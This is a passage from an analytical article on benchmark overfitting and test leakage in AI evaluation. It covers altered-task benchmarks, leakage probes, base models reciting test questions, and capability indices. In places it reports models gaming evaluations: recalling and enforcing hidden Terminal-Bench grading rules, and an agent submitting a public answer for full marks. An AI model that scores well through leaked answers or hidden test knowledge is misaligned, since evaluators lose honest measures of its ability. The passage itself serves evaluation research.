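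Recht and colleagues concluded that their new pictures were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest pictures from their pool of candidates, the models' ImageNet scores returned almost exactly to the original level. Their test was about 11 points harder even though they carefully followed the original method, which is a good reason to doubt that any single model's drop on a new version shows overfitting.

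On Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, organisers split the test data in two. Entrants see their scores on the public part throughout the competition, and the private part is used once, to decide the final ranking. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) points out that the two parts come from the same distribution, so they don't differ systematically in difficulty. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) compared the two rankings across 120 competitions and found "little evidence of substantial overfitting". *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes public scores as a remarkably good guide to the private ranking, even though thousands of teams can enter the same contest.

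A recent experiment suggests why rankings hold up so well. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 small models with different settings, such as learning rates. For each design, they tried 30 random settings and picked the best using either a separate validation set or the test set. Picking on the test set inflated scores by a small but real amount. The ranking of designs barely changed, though, when they all had this advantage.

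The result depends on everyone tuning their designs in the same way. Fregonara and colleagues say it is unfair to compare a design tuned on the test set with one tuned on a validation set, and they cite a case where one model, deliberately tuned on the test set, climbed into the top ranks of several leaderboards. Their experiment also used 30 random tries, a much weaker form of tuning than an automated search that learns from each score. Hardt points out that language-model developers choose their own training data, which is another reason to doubt that language-model rankings would hold.

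### GSM1k and its changing headline

The first results from GSM1k, in 2024, seemed to confirm this worry. The largest drop in a model's score from GSM8K to the new problems was 13 points in the first version of the GSM1k paper and 8 points in the later version.

The first version reported 1,250 problems and the second 1,205. More importantly, the first used the standard testing software with its default limit of 256 tokens (word fragments) per answer. The team then noticed that this cut some models off before they finished reasoning, and raised the limit to 1,000. A model that is cut off gets the problem wrong however well it can do arithmetic, and if its answers to the new problems were slightly longer, the limit would have lowered its score more on those. This could account for much of the change from 13 to 8, although the later paper doesn't attribute the change to it. The conclusions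 about some models also changed. The first version reported no sign of overfitting in any size of Meta's Llama 2, while the later one listed some Llama models among those that seemed to overfit.

The largest drop is a poor summary because it depends partly on luck. If 40 models had a true accuracy of 80%, no overfitting and independent errors, the largest drop between two tests of this size would still be about 3.5 points. The real figure is smaller because models share some errors. An 8-point drop is too large to be luck alone, though luck probably accounts for part of it.

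The pattern across model families is more convincing than a single drop in score. Nearly every size and release of Microsoft's Phi and of the openly downloadable Mistral models did better on GSM8K than on GSM1k. The strongest models of the time, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, showed little or no drop, and Anthropic's Claude models did slightly better on GSM1k. If GSM1k were much harder than GSM8K, the strongest models should have lost points too, although they may be less sensitive to a small increase in difficulty.

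The strongest models may have held up because their developers were more careful to keep test questions out of the training data, or because the models were so good at arithmetic that having seen the questions made no difference. Zhang, Da and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of overfitting, and it seems unlikely that the company cleaned the data for that model alone. If they are right, a small drop in score is evidence of real skill but doesn't show that the training data were clean.

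Overfitted models could still do mathematics. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems, but it solved more than half of them, about as many as a Llama model 25 times its size.

A drop in score also doesn't show what caused it. Math-Shepherd, one of the most overfitted models, showed few signs of having memorised GSM8K's questions. It had trained with feedback on the steps of its solutions, and the team suspects that this feedback carried information about GSM8K's reasoning. The Llemma models showed hardly any drop, even though their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data. So visible leakage and overfitting don't always occur together.

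### DeepSWE and its altered tasks

Fresh versions of coding benchmarks are harder to build, since each task needs its own project, a reference solution and automatic tests. *DeepSWE* (Shi, 2026) describes a benchmark of the same name from the company Datacurve, with 113 original programming tasks that have no published solution for a model to find. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, an article on newer coding benchmarks, gives the example of adding a step size to the way a small programming language selects part of a list. But the tasks lose this advantage as they circulate, because developers can train later models on them or on close imitations.

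The 89 altered tasks mentioned in the first section come from MaxxBench, which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo built from DeepSWE and released in October 2026. One change, for example, is to require lowercase file names. They updated the reference solutions and tests to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison for two models with the same harness throughout, giving each model four attempts per original task and two per altered task. It reports no margins of error, but the scores and the numbers of attempts are enough for rough ones:

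| | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original tasks | 75.8% | 83.8% |
| Altered tasks | 62.5% | 68.0% |
| Drop | 13.3 points | 15.8 points |
| 95% margin, for these 89 tasks | about ±8 | about ±8 |
| 95% margin, for other tasks like them | up to about ±13 | up to about ±12 |

The narrower margin covers only the variation from one attempt to the next. The wider one also includes the variation from which tasks happen to be in the benchmark, and is calculated as if the original and altered tasks were unrelated samples. Since each altered task is based on an original one, the true margin is probably between the two. Both models very likely did worse on these altered tasks, though the size of the drop is uncertain.

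The two drops differ by 2.5 points, but the margin of error on that difference is at least 11 points, so the data can't show whether Kimi overfitted more or less than DeepSeek.

They also can't show how much either model overfitted, because the altered tasks may be harder. Each adds a requirement, and a coding task usually counts as failed if any part is wrong. DeepSeek kept 82% of its original score and Kimi kept 81%. If each model did as well as before on the rest of the task but met the new requirement only about four times in five, its score would fall by about that much.

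This explanation is more convincing for some requirements than for others. A competent programmer who reads an instruction about lowercase file names will nearly always follow it. A model that can write the rest of the program but misses that instruction may be reproducing a familiar solution instead of reading the task. Changes to the starting code could be much harder to handle, so failing on them would be weaker evidence that the model is relying on a familiar solution.

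The failed attempts could help distinguish these explanations. If a model's program for an altered task fails the new tests but passes the original ones, the model probably solved the old task instead of the altered one. If the program fails both, the change probably made the task harder or more confusing. Testing models that finished training before DeepSWE appeared would also help, as would timing programmers on both versions.

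Changing the grader can also lower scores, even if the tasks stay the same. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduced stricter tests for SWE-bench Verified and applied them to 11,041 solutions from the benchmark's 30 leading agents. The stricter tests rejected 19.8% of the solutions the original tests had accepted. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place.

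The top agent fell four places largely because the leading agents' scores were close together. It lost 21% of its accepted solutions, only slightly more than the average. At the average rate, it would have lost 15.6 points instead of 16.6. Its fall is therefore weak evidence that it had fitted the original tests more than its rivals had. The results are stronger evidence that the original tests accepted many wrong fixes from all the leading agents.

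### FrontierCode

FrontierCode is a coding benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. Its graders ask whether a project's maintainers would accept a model's code, as well as whether the code works. In October 2026, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* published scores for eight models on the old and new versions, each at its best effort setting:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop |
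| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

The top six models scored within 8 points of each other on the old version, from 47.0% to 54.6%, but ranged from 23.9% to 45.5% on the new one.

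Cognition made version 2.0 harder on purpose, so these drops don't show that the earlier scores were inflated. The new reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines of code, and the tasks have 43% more blocking criteria, which are requirements a solution must meet to score anything. Harder tests often separate models that scored about the same on an easier test. Opus 5.5 and Muse Wonder may be almost equally good at small changes but very different at large ones.

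A fitted line is more informative than the raw drops here. For the seven models other than SWE-2, the scores closely follow

$$\text{new} = 2.61 \times \text{old} - 96.8$$

and none of the seven is more than 1.6 points away from the line. This pattern is what a harder test would produce. Overfitting could also produce it, but only if the weaker models had fitted version 1.1 more, and in steady proportion to their weakness.

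SWE-2 is the exception, scoring 23.9% on the new version when the line predicts about 34%. Cognition sells SWE-2 as well as running the benchmark, so it could easily have used version 1.1 to guide the model's development. That would explain the 10-point gap, whether the company trained on similar tasks or only used the scores to choose between versions of the model. But the gap could also exist because SWE-2 specialises in smaller jobs, and one outlier among eight models is weak evidence. Cognition deserves credit for publishing a result that moves its own model from third place to sixth. The drop also makes it less likely that the company designed the new version to favour SWE-2.

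### Saturation and secret tests

Companies often replace a benchmark because it has saturated and no longer separates the best models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 text-based benchmarks, calls a benchmark saturated if the leading models have statistically similar scores close to the highest level that seems achievable. If the scores are similar but there is still room to improve, it calls the benchmark stagnated. FrontierCode 1.1 was at most stagnated, since its best score was 55%.

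The saturation index is $e^{-R^2}$, where $R$ is the gap between the scores of the first- and fifth-ranked models divided by the standard error of that gap. A value near 1 means the top five models are indistinguishable. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which counts as high or very high saturation.

The count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error. They replace the number of questions with its square root to stop large tests from dominating the results. If the best model scores 90% and the fifth 87% on a test with 1,000 questions, they treat the test as if it had about 32, which gives an index of 0.87 and high saturation. With all 1,000 questions, the index would be about 0.01, because a 3-point gap on a test that large is probably real. The index also doesn't account for how close the scores are to the ceiling, so it can be high for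 a benchmark where scores have only stagnated.

Akhtar and colleagues expected public benchmarks to saturate faster than private ones, but found no meaningful difference. They conclude that hiding test data has no protective effect. But they compared 52 public benchmarks with only 8 private ones. If about half of each group had saturated, the margin of error on the difference would be about 37 percentage points, so the study could have missed a fairly large benefit from secrecy.

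Saturation is different from inflation. If the five best models have all learned to solve a set of algebra problems and score 97%, the test has saturated, but the scores are accurate. Akhtar and colleagues say that saturation is welcome when it reflects real mastery. A top score can be badly inflated even on a test that hasn't saturated, as when one model scores 70% because it memorised the answers and its rivals score 40%.

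Their result is therefore evidence about how long a test stays useful for ranking the best models. Models improve at the underlying skill, and developers learn what kind of questions to expect, even if they can't see them. The result isn't evidence that private scores are as inflated as public ones. To test that, researchers would have to give the same models matched public and private questions, as GSM1k did, and compare the drops in score. Evaluators who keep their tests secret, including some government institutes, can still catch a model that has memorised public questions, but they will have to replace or extend those tests as models improve.

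## How can leaked test questions be detected?

To establish that test questions leaked, researchers have to find them in the training data or find traces of them in the finished model. A lower score on new questions doesn't show whether the model saw the old ones during training.

### Four probes

The usual probes differ mainly in the access they need:

| Probe | What it needs | Innocent explanation for a positive result |
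| --- | --- | --- |
| Overlap search | The training data | The matching passages are common phrases or quotations |
| Prediction error | The model's probability for each token, and similar text it hasn't seen | The test questions are formulaic and easy to predict |
| Completing half a question | Only the ability to send prompts | The first half gives away the second |
| Ordering test | The model's probabilities, and a test file in arbitrary order | The order wasn't arbitrary |

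The most direct method is an overlap search, in which the developer cuts each test question into short runs of words and looks for the same runs in the training data. Outsiders can rarely do this because few companies publish their data, and the search misses translated or reworded questions. It can also hint at how much exposure affects scores. Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), cited in Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026), studied HumanEval and MBPP, two tests of short programming problems. They found gaps of 32% to 62.5% between models' performance on the problems most like the training data and on those least like it. Leakage may not explain the whole gap, since problems that appear all over the web tend to be easy, standard ones.

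Prediction error measures how much a text surprises the model. For a text of $T$ tokens it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that probability is always 50%, $L$ is 0.69, and if it is always 90%, $L$ is 0.11. Researchers compare the error on the test with the error on new questions of the same kind. A much lower error on the test suggests that the model has seen it, but the comparison is only as good as the match between the two sets.

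Anyone who can prompt a model can test for a leaked question by giving the model the first half and asking for the rest. An exact continuation is good evidence of a leak if it includes arbitrary details, such as the names and prices in a word problem, but poor evidence if the first half makes the rest easy to predict.

The ordering test uses the fact that most test files list their questions in no particular order. A model that never saw the file has no reason to find the published order more likely than any other. Researchers calculate the probability that the model gives to the whole file in its published order, then do the same for $m$ random orders. If $r$ of the random orders are at least as likely as the published one, then

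$$p = \frac{1 + r}{1 + m}$$

So if the model gives the published order a higher probability than all 999 random ones, $p$ is 1/1000, or 0.001. This is the only one of the four probes with a known false-alarm rate, but someone who runs the test on 100 clean models still has about a 10% chance of getting at least one $p$ that low. The test also misses leaks that don't preserve the order, such as a few questions quoted in a blog post, and a tiny $p$ doesn't measure how many points the model gained from the leak.

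### Base models that recite the test

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* uses a stricter version of the completion probe, in which the tester supplies no part of the question that the model might recite. The study covers four base models from the Chinese companies Baidu, DeepSeek, Tencent and Xiaomi. Base models have learned to continue text but have not been trained as assistants. For each of 20 benchmarks, the researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, let it keep writing after it had answered, and compared the extra text with the rest of the test.

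A question counted as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, any options or accompanying passage, and the reference answer. The researchers ignored differences in capital letters and spacing but rejected paraphrases. For HumanEval, the model had to reproduce the benchmark's own solution, so a different program that worked didn't count.

Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval and 85% of OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science and common sense. After answering one OpenBookQA question, it wrote out the next 15 in the order of the test file, and 14 of them matched completely. ERNIE and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base both reproduced a HumanEval problem that includes the misspelling "examble". It's hard to see how a model could do this without having trained on the test.

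All four models reproduced some of HumanEval, although DeepSeek's and Tencent's reproduced less than a tenth of it. Copies of the benchmark are probably common on the web. Only Baidu's ERNIE reproduced any complete OpenBookQA questions, so that leak probably came from something particular to Baidu's data. The outputs can't show whether anyone included the questions on purpose.

The WinoGrande benchmark gave false positives. Its sentences come in pairs that differ by a single word, so a model that sees one can write the other without having read it. All four models reproduced 13% to 14% of WinoGrande, including the two that reproduced almost nothing from other benchmarks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* says these matches aren't evidence of leakage.

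### What the Anti-Hack score measures

The researchers marked every reproduced question wrong and recalculated the scores to see how much they depend on leaked questions. They call the result the Anti-Hack score. ERNIE's average over the 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, which moved it from first to last among the four models.

The Anti-Hack score marks a question wrong if the model reproduces it. The score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do unaided, because the model might have solved some of the leaked questions anyway. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, this method cuts ERNIE's score from 91% to 17%, but ERNIE can almost certainly solve more than 17% of such problems unaided.

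A different adjustment is to leave the reproduced questions out altogether. The last column below does this, using the study's results for each benchmark, so its figures are approximate:

| Base model | Original average | Reproduced questions marked wrong (Anti-Hack) | Reproduced questions left out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 | 84 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 | 80 |
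| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 79.86 | 78.55 | 80 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 | 78 |

ERNIE still ranks first by this measure. Its score may be too high, because it still gets full credit for any leaked question that the probe missed. ERNIE's unaided average is therefore probably somewhere between 69 and 84, and the study doesn't establish whether it should rank first or last.

Individual benchmarks are more informative. ERNIE reproduced 155 of the 448 questions in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. It answered about 76% of those correctly but only 50% of the others. The other three models scored 48% to 51% on the whole test, so leakage could account for ERNIE's entire 8-point lead. The reproduced questions might also be easier, which the other models' scores on the same 155 would confirm or rule out. On GSM8K, by contrast, ERNIE answered about 86% of the unreproduced questions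 correctly, so its original score of 91% was fairly accurate.

The lower bound also depends on the probe finding every leak, and the strict matching rule misses some. HumanEval+ uses the same questions as HumanEval but has its own reference solutions. ERNIE reproduced 99% of the HumanEval+ questions, but only 6% together with the HumanEval+ solution, so it kept 79 of its 85 points there. If reproducing the question alone counted as a leak, ERNIE's average over all 20 benchmarks would fall to 61. The WinoGrande matches bias the score in the other direction, wrongly lowering it by about half a point for every model.

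### Hidden rules in Terminal-Bench

A coding agent can also show signs of leakage by knowing rules that nobody gave it. The instructions for an automatic reviewer in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) give the example of a model adding functions that the task didn't ask for and that it has no realistic reason to add.

Schaeffer and Räuker's November 2026 audit, *Kimi K3.1 Pro Recalls and Enforces Hidden Test Rules*, checked whether models stated grading rules from Terminal-Bench's hidden tests as if they were part of their instructions. According to *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro did this in 23.3% of its attempts, while Kimi K3 never did.

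The replication described in the first section found such statements on 14.3% of tasks, whereas the audit's 23.3% is a share of attempts. The two results don't conflict, because the replication covered only 63 tasks and its 95% interval, about 8% to 25%, includes the audit's figure.

In the replication, researchers also asked each model directly to list the instructions it had received. Kimi K3.1 Pro listed hidden rules on 34 of 66 tasks and Kimi K3 on 6. Models may make up plausible instructions in response to such a request, so K3's 6 tasks are a useful baseline for lucky guesses.

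Some of the examples are better evidence than others. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, and Kimi K3.1 Pro stated all four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. Any trained musician knows roughly what those ranges are, so the model might have guessed them. Guessing is a less likely explanation in a physics task, where the model considered an extra correction to its calculation and then decided against it, saying that its instructions prohibited the step. The task contains no such prohibition, and the hidden test accepts the answer the model got by leaving the correction out.

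The most convincing evidence comes from Schaeffer and Räuker's edited tasks. When they changed a task file to contradict a hidden rule, Kimi K3.1 Pro kept applying the old rule. If the model had worked out the rule from the file, its behaviour should have changed too. It could have learned the rules by reading the test files in training or by practising on tasks that those tests graded, and either would be leakage.

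If a test depends on a name or file path that the task never states and a programmer couldn't infer, a model that regularly passes it probably has information from outside the task. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, found that such tests affected 25 of the 98 graded milestones in the coding benchmark SWE-Milestone. The parts of the code they affected failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without the problem. The ranking of the models barely depended on these tests, so removing them would make the scores fairer without changing which model looks best.

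### How little a clean result proves

A model can pass all of these probes and still have trained on the test. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) showed this in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* by deliberately training models on half the questions from six mathematics and science tests. They then checked whether ten detection methods could tell those questions from the other half. They scored each method by how often it rated a randomly chosen seen question as more suspicious than an unseen one, so guessing would score 50%.

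A detector based on prediction error scored 75% at first. Its score fell to 61% after the contaminated model was trained further on clean data, and approached 50% as that training continued. Although the leak had become harder to detect, the model still benefited from it, averaging 45.6% on the six tests, compared with 40.5% for a model trained only on clean data.

The detectors did even worse on models that had already learned to reason before the contamination. Contamination raised one such model's average score from 48.4% to 60.1%, yet nearly all the detectors performed close to chance. Wang and colleagues found that these models had become more confident on unseen questions of the same kind as well as on the leaked ones, so the detectors had little difference to pick up.

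The models in these experiments were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and the results don't show how often companies contaminate their models. But a positive result is much stronger evidence of a leak than a negative result is of a clean model. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that half of all models have a leak, and that a probe catches 30% of leaks and wrongly flags 1% of clean models. A model that the probe flags then has a 97% chance of having a leak, while a model that it doesn't flag still has a 41% chance, down from 50%.

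### Why OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, which it helped create in 2024, and advised other companies to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: many of the tests reject correct solutions, and models have been trained on some of the answers.

The company's staff had picked out 138 tasks that its o3 model couldn't solve consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

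- In 35.5%, the tests demanded particular details of implementation. One bug fix in pylint, a program that checks Python code, passes only if it includes a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task never mentions.
- In 18.8%, the tests also checked for features that the task description left out.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved all the tasks except these would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room to measure real improvement.

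The faulty tasks also exposed leakage. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a new parameter, `edit_only`, which the task description didn't ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that the parameter was added in about version 4.1 of Django, the web software the task came from.

To look for leakage more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 was given the task, the human fix and the tests, and had up to 15 turns to draw out details that the other model shouldn't be able to produce. A separate AI judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. Each model reproduced the human fix, or exact details of the task description, for some tasks.

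The published examples vary in how strongly they suggest a leak. Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's ID and reproduced the description and the fix, including the line numbers. GPT-5.2 received a hint that the software shouldn't query the database when the username is missing, and most of the fix follows from that hint.

OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 500 tasks gave such results, or how many points leakage added to any model's score. The evidence is enough to distrust small differences between leading models, but it is weaker support for OpenAI's broader conclusion that gains on the benchmark no longer reflect meaningful improvements in real-world programming ability.

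OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement because the same probing had found fewer and milder leaks there. It withdrew that advice five months later, this time because of faulty tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some reject correct solutions and others accept incomplete ones. Leakage may still have raised scores. The best score had reached 80.3%, a few points higher than a model could get without passing any of the tasks whose tests or instructions OpenAI considers unfair. The models might have guessed what those tests required, or remembered it.

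### What a leakage report would have to contain

Companies already know that memorisation affects their scores. Ganhotra points out that footnotes in the 2026 launch announcements for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 mention signs of memorisation on the SWE-bench tests. He wants every leaderboard score to come with an audit trail that records how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated requirements the tests enforce, what the leakage checks found, and a second score on the cleaner part of the test, if there is one. He would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks, which outsiders can't currently check.

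Only the developer can search a model's training data for leaked questions. In a decontamination report, the developer would have to state which stages of training the search covered, including any synthetic data, and what counted as a match. The developer would then list the matching questions and say whether it removed them before training. It should report scores on the matching and non-matching questions separately, because a single adjusted average hides the difference between results like ERNIE's on GPQA and its on GSM8K. Benchmark makers can make the search easier by putting a canary string in their files, which is a unique piece of text that developers can filter out. OpenAI recommends both canary strings and password protection.

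For agents, the report also needs a log of each run's searches and the pages opened, since an agent can find the answers during the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of contamination from web searches. The agent may find the answer, the source text behind a question, or merely a page that identifies the benchmark. Without the log, readers can't tell which of these occurred.

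Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, specify what such a record should keep: the task and its rules, everything the agent did, the work it submitted and the grader's output. With these, a reviewer can check whether a shortcut existed, whether the agent used it and whether it earned credit. An agent that opens a file containing the answers but submits its own work hasn't inflated its score. To measure the inflation, the reviewer also needs a score on the same task with the shortcut closed:

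$$G = S_{\text{exploit}} - S_{\text{intended}}$$

In one of their cases, an agent was asked for an efficient sorting procedure and told that the best known solution was public. It submitted that solution and received full marks, with no sign in the record that it had searched for one of its own.

Other people can use all of this only if it is available for each task. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI published its overall findings on SWE-Bench Pro but not its verdicts on individual tasks, so nobody else can exclude the broken tasks and recalculate a model's score.

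## What does a model's pattern of scores across many benchmarks show?

Companies rarely publish task-by-task records, but outsiders can compare a model's overall scores on dozens of benchmarks. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, so researchers can estimate a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on the rest. If the model has overfitted that benchmark, its actual score should be higher than the estimate.

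### Why scores rise together

Epoch AI used rank correlations to measure how similarly different benchmarks rank models. A rank correlation is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order and around 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Epoch sorted its benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, and kept only those where every pair had at least five models in common. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones. So a model's rank on one benchmark predicts its rank on a benchmark in another category nearly as well as on one in the same category.

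These correlations arise partly because the models were released years apart. Suppose, as an invented example, that ten models from 2020 and ten from 2025 take two tests. Every newer model beats every older one on both tests, but within each group of ten the two rankings are unrelated. The rank correlation is still 0.75, even though neither test helps predict which 2025 model will do best on the other. Something like this happens with METR Time Horizons, which measures how long a task models can complete. It covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank those two the same way. Epoch AI also says that a wide range of release dates helps explain the high correlations for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, even though current models differ.

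Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to remove the effect of dates from the scores of 19 models on the same five benchmarks. He fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed how far each model was above or below it. Before this correction, a single dimension explained 90% of the variation in scores, which implies an average correlation of about 0.87 between the benchmarks. Afterwards it explained 77%, and the average correlation was 0.71. (Krakauer compares the 0.71 with 0.82, but that average covers a different set of eight benchmarks.) In this small sample, dates therefore account for some of the correlation between benchmarks, but not all of it.

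Statisticians call such a dimension a general factor. The term comes from the study of human intelligence. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and the first dimension typically explains 40% to 60% of the variation in scores.

One reason language models' scores correlate across benchmarks is model size. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* found an average rank correlation of 0.64 between 19 reasoning tasks for openly downloadable models, which fell to 0.48 after controlling for the number of parameters. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) analysed similar models on six benchmarks. Three dimensions explained about 95% of the variation in scores, but only the first clearly rose with training compute.

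Estimates of how much the general factor explains vary widely. It accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), but only about half in an analysis by Epoch AI. The two analyses used different samples and methods, and the method alone can change the estimate substantially. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, one factor explained 72% of the shared variation in the raw scores. The largest factor explained only 41% when the analysis used the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. The thesis credits its new statistical model, which accounts for model size, with removing the dominant factor, but changing the scale had the same effect without the new model.

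A general factor also doesn't show that models have a single general ability. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on each one because customers want models that can do many things. In the contingent world, a good score is poor evidence about a new kind of task, because developers may not have worked on the abilities it needs.

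### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Item response theory, which US government evaluators also apply to AI models, comes from educational testing. It lets examiners compare students who sat different exams, as long as enough of the exams have students in common. The Epoch AI Capabilities Index uses the same idea to combine benchmarks into one scale. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

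$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where:

- $C_m$ is the model's capability.
- $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale as capability.
- $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability.
- $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1.

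A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability. WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark, and ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles, have the same estimated difficulty, but going from 20% to 80% takes a capability gain of about 35 index points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at distinguishing models whose capability is close to its difficulty, while WeirdML can distinguish models over a wider range of capability.

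*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. About four-fifths of the possible scores were missing. The method can still place two models with no benchmark in common on the same scale, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks. It searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce the known scores, without using the models' release dates or the amount of computing that went into them.

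The scale needs a fixed point, because adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of the WinoGrande benchmark at 0 and its slope at 1. On that scale, GPT-4 was at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, and the best models were improving by about 0.55 units a year. The published index rescales these numbers so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

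Standard item response theory uses the answers to individual questions, whereas the index uses each benchmark's average score. This makes far more data available, but the result then depends on how people group questions into benchmarks. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight.

### A worked residual

A residual is the difference between a model's actual score and the score the fit predicts. Suppose a model has a capability of 2.6, and a benchmark has a difficulty of 2.1 and a slope of 2. The predicted score is $\sigma(2 \times 0.5) = \sigma(1)$, or 73%. If the model scores 85%, the residual is 12 points.

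To express this as capability, the formula has to run backwards:

$$C = D + \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{s}{1-s} = 2.1 + \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{0.85}{0.15} \approx 2.97$$

where $s$ is the actual score. On this benchmark the model performs like one with a capability of 2.97, which is 0.37 units above its general level. At 0.55 units a year, that is about eight months of progress.

The same 12 points can represent very different amounts of progress:

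| Predicted score | Actual score | Extra capability | Months of progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 62% | 0.24 | 5 |
| 73% | 85% | 0.37 | 8 |
| 87% | 99% | 1.35 | 29 |

The last row is also the least reliable, because near the top of the scale a few questions can change the estimate by a year or more.

A single 12-point residual is hardly a reason to suspect overfitting. In the data from Ho and colleagues, the predictions missed the actual scores by about 10 points (the root mean square error). Some of those scores came from different harnesses, which can easily cause differences of that size, and other misses come from models' real strengths and weaknesses.

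The residual also understates the anomaly, because the suspicious score is used to estimate the model's capability. Suppose the model has only four scores, the minimum for inclusion in the index, and they count equally. If the other three put its capability at 2.6 and the suspicious one puts it at 2.97, the estimate will be about 2.69. The predicted score then rises to 77%, and the residual shrinks from 12 points to 8. An investigator who suspects one benchmark should therefore estimate the model's capability from the others and use that estimate to predict the score on the suspected one.

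### Specialisation by lab

Residuals are more informative when several models from one lab all score above prediction, or all below it, on the same benchmark. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models generally scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and lower than predicted on GeoBench, a multimodal (image and text) test. Google's Gemini models showed the reverse. The researchers call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimises its models more for code, and Google DeepMind more for multimodal tasks. The evidence is weak partly because successive models from one lab aren't independent.

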